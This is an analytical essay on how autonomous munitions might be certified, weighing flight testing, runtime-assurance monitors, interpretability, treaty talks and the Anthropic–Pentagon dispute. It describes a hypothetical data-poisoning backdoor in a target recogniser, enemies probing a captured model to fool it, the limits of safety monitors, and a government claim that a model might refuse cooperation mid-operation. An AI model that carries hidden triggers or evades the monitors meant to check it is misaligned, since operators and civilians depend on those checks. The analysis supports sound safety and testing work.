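Defenders of the behavioural view often point out that society trusts many things without knowing how they work inside. An examiner licenses a pilot after watching her fly, without studying her brain. Police forces test a sniffer dog by hiding explosives and counting how many it finds, though nobody can say exactly what the dog smells. Regulators have approved medicines, including anaesthetics, based on clinical trials while scientists still argued about how they worked. Defenders therefore see little reason to require a full account of a munition's neural network.

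This seems a good reply to anyone who demands complete understanding before any use, but each comparison leaves something out.

A flight examiner can learn a lot from a short flight because he already knows a great deal about people. Someone who can recognise a runway in sunshine can nearly always recognise it in drizzle, but the same can't be assumed of a neural network. Tate and Sparrow (2018), who work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, make a related point about rifles in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*. A rifle's safety certificate covers the risk that it explodes in the soldier's face, but not the risk that he shoots a civilian. Armies try to prevent that by screening and training soldiers, and nobody tries to prove that an infantryman will never do it. An autonomous weapon may need convincing evidence about the risk to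 civilians, because its design has to provide the protection that screening and training provide with a soldier.

The dog is a closer match because it may have learned to smell the trainer's gloves instead of the explosive, just as the recogniser learned track marks instead of tanks. Good trainers guard against this by changing the gloves and the packaging. But a badly trained recogniser may be in ten thousand munitions by the end of the year, while a dog with the same flaw misleads only one handler, who is standing next to it and can overrule it.

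The pill on sale is chemically the same as the pill in the trial, but a retrained recogniser is more like a new drug under an old name. Most diseases also don't adapt to treatment. Bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics are perhaps the nearest medical equivalent to an enemy who adapts, and doctors treating them can't rely on old trials either. So the analogies support certifying on behaviour when the tests resemble the actual use and the product stays the same. Both conditions are hard to meet for a munition that is updated 26 times a year and faces an enemy who adapts.

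### Why the envelope is hard to draw

A tyre manufacturer also faces more combinations of road, weather and temperature than it could ever test. It can test a sample of them because engineers know which conditions matter and how they affect the tyre. If a tyre grips well at 5 and at 15 degrees, it will grip well at 10. Tate and Sparrow explain that this kind of sampling works only if testers know which conditions matter, there aren't too many of them, and performance either changes smoothly between the tested points or changes abruptly where testers know it will. Tate and Sparrow expect autonomous systems to fail at least some of these requirements.

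The track marks show that fixed limits can omit a relevant condition. An approval for "open farmland" would have kept the munition out of the town, but only by luck, since nobody knew that the ground surface mattered. The same approval would have let a unit use it in a hard frost, when tanks leave almost no marks. Testers could avoid this by approving only conditions identical to those on the range, but no two fields are identical, so the weapon could never be used anywhere else.

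Tate and Sparrow therefore want testers to look for failures instead of sampling evenly. They borrow from the philosopher Karl Popper the idea that a theory becomes trustworthy by surviving serious attempts to refute it. A weapon would likewise count as dependable to the extent that testers had tried their hardest to make it fail and could not. This is a reason to fly the munition over frozen fields and building sites, but testers still wouldn't know when they had looked hard enough, or how many successful trials they needed to claim a given failure rate.

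### Faster tests

In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue that faster fielding requires faster testing. Both are former Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation, and they object to Hegseth's decision in 2025 to cut their former office's resources by 80%. They also think that months saved by thin testing may be lost after a weapon is delivered, because commanders hesitate to use a system if they don't know its limits. This is plausible, but they argue from experience and give no figures, and former directors could be expected to value the office's work.

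In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt, Guertin and the engineer John Robert (2026) describe how testers could save time. They propose, for example, counting evidence from developmental testing towards the operational verdict. At present the manufacturer's engineers may fly the munition 200 times, and then soldiers start again with a separate campaign. If soldiers and independent testers took part in the earlier flights and agreed on what to record, the final campaign would only have to collect the evidence still missing. Tate and Sparrow go further and suggest that the evidence might include a system's whole test history, including every failure and repair.

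That only works if manufacturers report their failures honestly. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, warns that punishing people for every failed test teaches them to show fewer failures rather than build better weapons. As an example of a hidden fault, he cites six F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications as they crossed the international date line in 2007. Engineers soon fixed the software, but a company that feared for its contract might instead have quietly kept its aircraft away from the line. Wood wants testers to treat dangerous behaviour in a test as a fault to repair, and as grounds for cancelling the weapon only if nobody can repair it or reduce the risk enough.

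Simulation can save more time than any other method, because a computer can simulate thousands of missions overnight. But simulated missions are evidence only if they match real ones, and testers have to check this with live flights. The F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment was useful but hard to build. According to Schmidt and Guertin, the programme abandoned its first design and started again. The second version was good enough to support the decision on full-rate production, and testers could use it to try combat scenarios that were too expensive or dangerous for a range. But by the time it was ready, the manufacturer had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults that testers then found cost more to correct.

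Automated regression testing is probably the most useful tool for updates. A computer repeats a stored set of tests after every change to check that nothing has got worse. For the munition, the set could contain recorded flights from every range and every image that an earlier version misjudged. A new recogniser that mistakes combine harvesters for tanks would fail within hours if the set included harvesters. Schmidt and Guertin would also release updates to a few users first, in a form that engineers can quickly withdraw.

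Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks that even this may be too slow if every update has to go back to a central laboratory. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he predicts updates within "hours and days, not months and years", and suggests training people to test AI inside fighting units. He wants testing to continue for as long as a system is in service. He also worries that testing will be neglected for fear of losing to China, and that forces will then discover in battle that their systems don't work as intended.

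Schmidt and Guertin acknowledge that the tools for automating realistic operational tests are mostly prototypes, and that simulation cannot yet replace live trials. They insist that "no black-box algorithm should certify a weapon without human judgment". They also don't judge a weapon by its behaviour alone. They list explaining how models reach their conclusions among the things that build trust in AI, which is closer to what critics of the behavioural view want.

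### Fencing in the learned component

Testers will always miss some situations, so engineers also add runtime assurance, a simple, separately verified monitor that overrides the learned component when it is about to break a stated limit. The best-known example, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, protects human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an F-16 student passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then the system, which the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

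A neural network could take the student's place without any change to the method:

1. The main controller, whether a pilot or a network, gives a command, such as a steeper turn.
2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, height, speed and attitude, and compares them with a map of the terrain.
3. It predicts whether the aircraft could still recover safely if the backup controller took over a moment later.
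4. If so, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If not, the backup controller takes over now and flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. Once the aircraft is safe, the main controller gets it back.

The third step matters because a vehicle can be within its limits and already doomed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet. The monitor must keep the car in the smaller set of states from which it can still stop. For a car with speed *v*, distance *d* to the wall and maximum braking *a*, these are the states in which

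v² ≤ 2ad

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the monitor has to apply the brakes at least 25 metres from the wall.

Aircraft seldom allow such a neat formula, so the monitor can simulate the recovery instead. Let φ(t, x) be the state that an aircraft now in state x would reach after t seconds under the backup controller. State x is safe if

φ(t, x) ∈ C for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ B

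where C is the set of states within the limits and B is a smaller set, such as level flight at a safe height, in which the backup controller can keep the aircraft indefinitely. The aircraft must therefore stay within the limits throughout the recovery and finish somewhere it can remain.

The munition could use the same method to stay inside the box the soldier drew. An aircraft at speed V and bank angle β turns in a circle of radius V²/(g tan β), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 metres per second and a 45-degree bank, this is about 163 metres. If the munition is flying straight at the edge of the box, the monitor must start the turn at least that far away, plus room for wind and the time it takes to bank.

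This calculation doesn't use the recogniser. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a main advantage of runtime assurance, since engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller. The manufacturer could retrain the recogniser every two weeks and the boundary check would still hold. Engineers would have to redo the check if an autopilot update or a heavier warhead changed how the munition turns.

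Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their monitor mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft gets closer to a limit, rather than switching suddenly from one to the other. In one test they set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet and told the pilot to try to fly through both. The monitor kept the aircraft within these limits. It passed all 14 test points over five flights, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. The tests did not show how well the monitor works with a neural network, because a human was flying, but a pilot trying to break the limits is a fairly demanding test.

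The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. Singletary and colleagues treated the aircraft as a point and left out wind, so a real aircraft could drift outside the limits despite the mathematical guarantee. Tate and Sparrow add that each monitor is a new component to verify. A monitor can stop a bad controller from causing a crash but can't make the controller do its job, and Hobbs and colleagues see runtime assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it.

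### The X-62A

The modified F-16, the X-62A, has also been the main test of whether learned controllers can fly a fighter safely. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the project, called Air Combat Evolution (ACE). DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI agents first flew the aircraft in early December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the project made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight.

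The team could move this fast because it did not have to trust the agents. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time. The engineers began with defensive manoeuvres and only later let the agents attack head-on, in passes that brought the two aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The X-62A also has a "safety trip system". An official quoted by AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, said it let the team update the agents and fly them again within hours without airworthiness or safety problems.

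Kohler writes that the pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. However, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the agents had developed new manoeuvres in simulation that excited their developers but led test pilots to keep switching the AI off in the air. The two accounts are compatible if the pilots did this on earlier flights, since Kohler's statement covers only the dogfights. Wallin concludes that developers should involve operators much earlier. A test pilot who watched the simulations might have identified in an afternoon which manoeuvres he would never accept.

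The X-62A tests are good evidence that a team can change learned flight software quickly without endangering the aircraft. They are weaker evidence for weapons in service, because a munition has no test pilot on board. The agents also did not have to identify the enemy in the dogfights, since the other aircraft was there as their opponent.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The US Air Force is now testing similar ideas on Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jets without a cockpit that fly alongside crewed fighters. Two of them are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The service wants 500 of these jets ready for combat by 2032.

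The tests have added tasks gradually. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that General Atomics flew a YFQ-42A for over four hours with software from another company, Collins Aerospace, while a person on the ground sent mission-level commands. A government reference architecture connected the mission software to the aircraft. This should in principle let the Air Force change the software that plans a mission without rebuilding the software that keeps the aircraft in the air.

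In July 2026 an experimental unit flew the YFQ-44A in an exercise and practised refuelling it, loading it with inert missiles and launching it again. The Air Force's operational testers were there to collect data (Military Embedded Systems, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*, 2026). This is close to Schmidt and Guertin's recommendation that users and operational testers be present while the design can still change. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported plans for a bigger trial, Emerald Flag, with crewed aircraft.

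In October an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A broad tactical orders in flight and left the manoeuvres to its software, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported on 1 December that a YFQ-42A had since fired a missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, at a target that existed only as digital data.

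The Air Force signed production contracts with both companies in June, before the F-22 test and the missile launch. This schedule saves time, but testers could find faults after the factory has started work, as they did with the F-35. Software faults are a smaller risk because engineers can replace software on a finished aircraft, whereas a mistake in the wing or the weapons bay would cost far more to fix.

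None of this tests whether the aircraft can choose its own targets. Horowitz notes that the current design leaves the use of force to a human pilot flying alongside. He imagines a second generation that a commander could send into a war zone to find and shoot down enemy bombers. That would be an autonomous weapon, and its makers would first have to show in tests that it can tell bombers from other aircraft.

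### What a monitor cannot check

All the limits in these examples depend on things that an instrument can measure without the neural network. An altimeter measures height, a satellite receiver measures position, and a clock measures the time since launch. These measurements can be wrong. If the enemy sends false satellite signals, for example, the munition may leave its box while the monitor still shows it inside, so engineers may need a second way to measure position.

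No instrument of this kind can detect whether the object below is a lawful target. The munition carries a recogniser because nothing else on board can distinguish a tank from an excavator. If the monitor relies on the recogniser, it will repeat the recogniser's mistakes. Over the building site, the monitor would confirm that the munition was inside the box, at the right height and within its time limit, and would allow the munition to dive on the excavator.

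The munition has a safe backup, because it can hold off without endangering the people below, whereas a falling F-16 has to act at once. The difficulty is that the monitor cannot detect when the munition should hold off, and a munition that always held off would be useless as a weapon.

Engineers can add a second source of information, which sometimes works well, as with the guns that defend warships against missiles. Radar can measure an object's speed and direction, and an object flying straight at a warship at several hundred metres per second is very probably a missile. Friendly vehicles can carry transponders, which would let a monitor veto an attack on them, and a stored map can rule out hospitals as targets.

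On land these checks leave large gaps. Civilians don't carry military transponders, and ambulances move. A heat sensor wouldn't help much with the excavator, which is also large, hot, metal and on tracks. A second neural network could catch some of the first one's errors, but if both teams took their training pictures on the same muddy ranges, both networks may have learned to rely on track marks. Whether an attack is lawful can also depend on facts that no picture of the vehicle shows clearly, such as whether its crew is trying to surrender.

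Commanders can instead draw the box where they have good reason to believe there are no civilians. A human then supplies the knowledge the weapon lacks, and the monitor only has to keep the munition inside the box. This could work along a static front line with empty villages on either side. It would be much harder in a city or during a fast advance, and civilians can walk into the box after launch. In those cases the box does little to protect them, and their safety depends mainly on how well the recogniser works and how well it has been tested.

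## The case for requiring knowledge of internal behaviour

Even with monitors and fixed limits, a weapon still relies on its recogniser to classify what the sensors detect. Some researchers, lawyers and governments don't think good test results are enough to justify trusting those classifications. They want officials to approve a weapon only if somebody also knows what its neural network represents and which of these representations cause it to attack. Almost all of them would keep the tests, but they disagree about how detailed this knowledge must be and who should have it.

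### What tests can leave hidden

The munition that looked for track marks passed its tests for the wrong reason, and a thousand more flights over soft ground would only have made the testers more confident. To find the flaw, they had to suspect that the surface mattered, out of many other possible factors such as the season or the make of camera. A researcher who had found the network's feature for track marks could have told them to vary the surface. Choosing better tests is probably the most practical reason for inspecting a network, although an imaginative test team might have tried a paved road without that help.

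A fault can also stay hidden during testing. Suppose the manufacturer buys 50,000 labelled photographs from a subcontractor, where a saboteur has labelled 200 tanks with a white ring on the turret as tractors. The recogniser learns to find tanks but ignore any with a white ring. No tester thinks of painting a white ring on a tank, so the munition passes. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a network with this kind of fault, which read ordinary road signs about as well as a clean network but mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. Such triggers can also arise by accident. If one camera with a scratched lens took most of the training pictures of tractors, a scratch on the munition's own lens could make it ignore tanks.

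Sabotage is harder to rule out when many companies contribute parts. Davidovic and Regan, in *AI-Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, expect a range of firms to supply different pieces of the AI in weapons. An inspector might notice a feature that responds to white rings and ask why a tank recogniser has it. But she would have to find it among thousands of others, and a competent saboteur would try to hide it.

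A failure rate is an average over the conditions that testers tried, and an enemy can choose worse ones. Suppose a munition's target recogniser misses two tanks in 100. That is a good result if only chance and the weather decide which two. But an enemy who captures a munition can show it thousands of pictures until he learns what makes it miss, and then make all his tanks look like that. He could also make track marks leading to a parked bus, so that the recogniser might mistake it for a tank. Davidovic and Regan consider the risk of such deception especially high for weapons, because war by definition involves an adversary.

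Developers who know about the track marks can work out these tricks before the enemy does. But a certificate that listed what the recogniser relies on would help the enemy trick it, so officials would have to keep the certificate secret, and outsiders could not check it.

Knowing how a system decides also helps engineers repair it after a failure. When the F-22s lost their navigation at the date line, engineers could look for the fault in code that people had written. If a weapon attacks a school bus because its recogniser misidentified the bus, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The manufacturer will probably add pictures of school buses to the training data, and the next version will not attack school buses. But if the recogniser was responding to the pair of tyre marks behind the bus, the next version may still attack a milk lorry on the same muddy road.

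People are harder to hold responsible for an attack that nobody can explain, because the commander, the operator and the manufacturer can all blame the network. But a state can still make a commander or a company answer for the result whatever happened inside the network, much as a dog's owner answers for its bites. Investigators also often lack simpler evidence, such as a reliable log of who selected the targets. Tan recounts how Turkish Kargu-2 drones engaged retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which their manufacturer disputes. Such a log would settle the dispute without anyone looking inside a network.

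### How much knowledge, and for whom

Davidovic, a philosopher, and Regan, a law professor, call for "appropriate explainability", along with testing throughout a weapon's life, gradual fielding and a clearly defined operating envelope. They argue that a state has moral duties while it prepares for war, including a duty to test AI weapons rigorously before deploying them.

What is appropriate depends on who needs the explanation. An operator has to judge how far to rely on the machine in front of him. Testers have to draw the envelope, and Davidovic and Regan list three ways in which transparency helps them:

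- Diagnosis: finding out why the munition attacked an excavator, so that someone can fix it.
- Prediction: forecasting how it will behave in the town.
- Bounding: learning where dependable performance ends, and when someone has to watch the weapon because no rule will keep it safe.

Much of this can be done without looking inside the network. Davidovic and Regan recommend, for example, "shadow testing", in which a system decides what it would do but cannot act on the decision. The munition could fly over the front without a warhead and record every object it would have attacked. After a few flights, the excavators would stand out in the record. Davidovic and Regan also want systems to record data about their internal processing, and they report that some observers consider explainability a prerequisite for adequate testing, and so for deployment. They don't specify how deep the explanation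 must go. In the journal version of their argument, *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, they count opacity among the distinctive risks of such weapons, but think states may have to accept some risk of failure and make sure systems fail "gracefully".

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a study by Arthur Holland Michel for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do, while understandability depends on the person as well as the machine. An engineer and a platoon leader, for example, can differ greatly in how well they understand the same system. Michel sets no single threshold, because the level a military needs varies with the system and its use.

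Some people want to better understand how AI models work internally because they want the military to use more AI. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House observed that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes models hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence and other fields where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA. It does not bar the Pentagon from fielding a model that nobody understands. NSPM-11 came closer to a requirement eleven months later by defining steerability in terms of a system's internal behaviour.

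The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes a stricter rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). It would forbid the use of an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. An interpretable model is one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. An opaque network with an explanation added afterwards does not qualify. Under this rule, the munition's manufacturer would have to show that no interpretable recogniser finds tanks as well as his does. He might be able to show this for camera images, and the rule would then let him use the opaque network.

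Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI's opacity keeps it out of many safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully set limits on how a model will behave. Anthropic later had a dispute with the Pentagon over one such use.

### The Red Cross position

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict all others. If states adopted these rules in a treaty, a Barrier Removal Board could not waive them as it can a Pentagon policy.

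The ICRC's reasons are mainly legal. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the ICRC has warned that autonomous weapons make these rules harder to follow because their effects are difficult to predict and limit. For example, a commander cannot judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive if she cannot estimate how many her weapon will cause.

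In November 2026 the ICRC added the worry that AI systems were showing their potential to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them (ABC Color, *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas*, 2026, in Spanish). Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the issue of human control at the UN Security Council on 24 November (ICRC, 2026).

The ICRC's proposed ban concerns a weapon's effects rather than its neural network. If testers can predict what the munition will hit in empty farmland, a lenient reader could say that they understand its effects, even though nobody has examined the recogniser. The word "explain" is harder to satisfy this way, because explaining why the munition dived on an excavator requires some knowledge of how it decides. The ICRC proposes a harsher penalty than Davidovic and Regan do, but it does not clearly demand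 a deeper understanding.

### Article 36

Many states already have a legal duty to investigate what a new weapon will do. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

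Article 36 prescribes no method, so lawyers can disagree about how much they need to know. One lawyer might approve the munition for open farmland because it did well in tests on that terrain. A stricter colleague could object that the next field will differ from the test range in ways nobody has listed. Unless she knows what the recogniser responds to, she cannot tell which differences matter, and so cannot determine whether using the munition there would be lawful. The stricter reading seems reasonable for a weapon that searches for its own targets, but it goes beyond the wording of the article.

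Davidovic and Regan sympathise with legal scholars who want lawyers to work alongside testers instead of waiting for their results. Engineers might then have to write legal requirements into the technical specification. A new environment that requires more tests might also require another legal review. Lawyers reviewing the munition would then have to keep up with its fortnightly updates.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

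States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

An expert group under the convention spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But the experts removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from the final version. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames certain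 states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text. The experts also removed references to design and development, which matters because developers are best placed to inspect a network.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it is not a neutral observer of its opponents. Still, the American position is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's own directive, which requires that relevant personnel be able to explain and audit the technologies. Perhaps the US delegation objects to an international obligation rather than to explainability itself.

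The convention's parties held a review conference from 16 to 20 November. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Early on Saturday 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise under which the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

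Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee in which 163 states called for negotiations (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Newspapers disagreed about what the conference had decided. ABC Color reported that countries would open formal negotiations, but Khaama Press reported that they had failed to agree to do so.

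The many states that want a treaty don't necessarily want inspection of neural networks. A government can support a ban on weapons that target people without having any opinion on interpretability. The experts' text no longer includes explainability, so supporters of explainability will have to get it restored by 2028, over the objections of states that can veto the result.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

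The best-known dispute of 2026 over autonomous weapons began with a contract. Anthropic, which makes the large language model Claude, insisted that the government not use Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

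Anthropic's objection that the technology is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons concerns how the system behaves, so good test results could in principle answer it. The company did not make its consent depend on anyone first understanding the model's internals, although its chief executive had argued that such understanding was urgent. The objection therefore gives only indirect support to requiring knowledge of a system's internals.

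The Pentagon's demand was more about authority than reliability. It held that a supplier should not forbid any lawful use of its product. On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, to keep its products out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order permanently blocks the supply chain risk designation under one of the laws, but the Pentagon may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

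The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. The department had told the court that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It cited an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with some questions, and a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms of use. The majority found the concern reasonable even without hostile intent by the company, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge would have required malice.

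*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the judges also considered how the company trains the model, and concluded that the training method itself could constrain military operations (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). So the Pentagon, which wants to field AI quickly, won partly by arguing that training may have given a model tendencies that emerge at the worst moment. Tests can easily miss a refusal that occurs only in the middle of an operation. The department's lawyers didn't ask for interpretability, but their argument could be used to support requiring it.

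Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, warning that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), which was still pending two days later. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Until then the designation stands, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as binding.

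The same article points out that the government could now use this law against other American suppliers whose restrictions interfere with military operations. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use. A supplier who thinks its model isn't ready for a weapon can still decline the contract, but selling the model with conditions will be risky. That leaves the government's testers and reviewers to stop an unready system, and they usually know less about the model than the company that trained it.

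### Objections

Explanations can do harm if people believe them too readily. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. People were more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, right or wrong, when it gave explanations. An operator with five seconds to stop a munition would probably be no more critical of an explanation than someone rating reviews at a desk.

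This is a good reason to test whether explanations help operators before putting them on their screens. It is a weaker argument against an inspector's explanations, because she has days to work and can check them by switching features off. But even her findings could mislead. If she finds a feature that responds to gun barrels, an official may be falsely reassured and sign without ever hearing about the white rings.

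Critics also object that armies don't ask this much of soldiers. A pilot who mistakes one helicopter for another may not know what misled him, and his account afterwards may be partly invented. Davidovic and Regan borrow a reply from Heather Roff and David Danks, who distinguish two kinds of trust. People trust a tool because it behaves predictably. They trust a comrade in unfamiliar situations because repeated dealings with him have taught them his values and motives. Roff and Danks argue that the more a weapon learns and adapts, the harder it will be for its human team-mates to know what guides it.

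Armies want to know what drives a soldier, and they can find out easily by living and training with him. A unit's experience with a munition may not stay valid long enough for this to work, because the manufacturer will replace the munition's recogniser many times in the year the unit might spend getting to know it.

Advocates of speed give most weight to the objection that rivals will not follow such a rule. Tan describes the Russian V2U, a loitering munition deployed in February 2025 that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Russia probably did not delay it to study its neural network. A country that insists on inspection may therefore field its weapons later than an enemy that does not.

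Supporters can answer that the duty to spare civilians still applies when the enemy ignores it, and that a munition that fails to attack tanks on asphalt gives no military advantage. Davidovic and Regan add that haste spreads between states. A state cannot see from outside whether a rival's weapon uses AI or how well it works, so it is likely to assume the worst and rush its own weapons into service. They suggest that governments stop talking about an "AI arms race", commit publicly to testing before deployment, and publish how they test without revealing technical details.

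That might slow a race between countries at peace, but it offers little to Ukraine, which is already under attack. Such a country may well find a three-day inspection worth the wait, but a six-month inspection would be worth it only if it prevented a very large mistake.

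## Whether testing alone can support a certificate

Nobody would need to inspect the recogniser if flight tests could show how the munition will behave in war. How much they can show depends partly on arithmetic.

### How many flights a claim needs

Suppose the munition has a fixed probability p of attacking something it shouldn't on any one flight, and that no flight affects another. The chance that it completes n flights without a wrong attack is then

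(1 − p)ⁿ

After n clean flights, testers can ask how large p could be before such a run would be surprising. They usually draw the line at 5%, and rule out any p that would produce n clean flights less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below this limit. This means a munition with a higher rate would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such test campaigns. It doesn't mean this munition has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how good such munitions usually are.

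These figures are illustrative, because the munition is invented and 20 flights a week is a guess at what a test range could manage. To claim a rate below 1 wrong attack in 100 flights, testers need 299 flights without a wrong attack, which take 15 weeks. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995, which take about 150 weeks, or nearly three years. If the munition would save ten lives a month, as in the earlier example, it would have saved about 35 lives during the shorter campaign and about 345 during the longer one.

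A single wrong attack raises the number of flights required from 299 to 473. Even good munitions will often fail the 299-flight test. One that makes a wrong attack once in 200 flights, half the 1-in-100 rate the standard allows, would still have about a 78% chance of making at least one in 299 flights.

A standard based on human performance is easier to meet. If human crews attack the wrong vehicle five times in 100, testers need only 59 flights without such an error to show that the munition does better, and they can finish in three weeks. This is a strong argument for certifying tested behaviour, as long as the munition has not changed by then.

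### When the munition changes every two weeks

A version that lasts two weeks gets only 40 flights. Even if all of them are free of failures, testers can claim only that the failure rate is below about 7.2%, and by then the manufacturer has replaced that version.

| Clean flights | Weeks at 20 flights a week | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (one version) | 2 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 3 | 5% |
| 299 | 15 | 1% |
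| 320 (eight versions pooled) | 16 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 150 | 0.1% |

Pooling the flights of eight successive versions is justified only if testers have grounds to believe that the updates left target selection unchanged, because the formula assumes a single fixed p. If the eighth version chooses targets differently from the first seven, 280 of the 320 flights are evidence about versions no longer in use.

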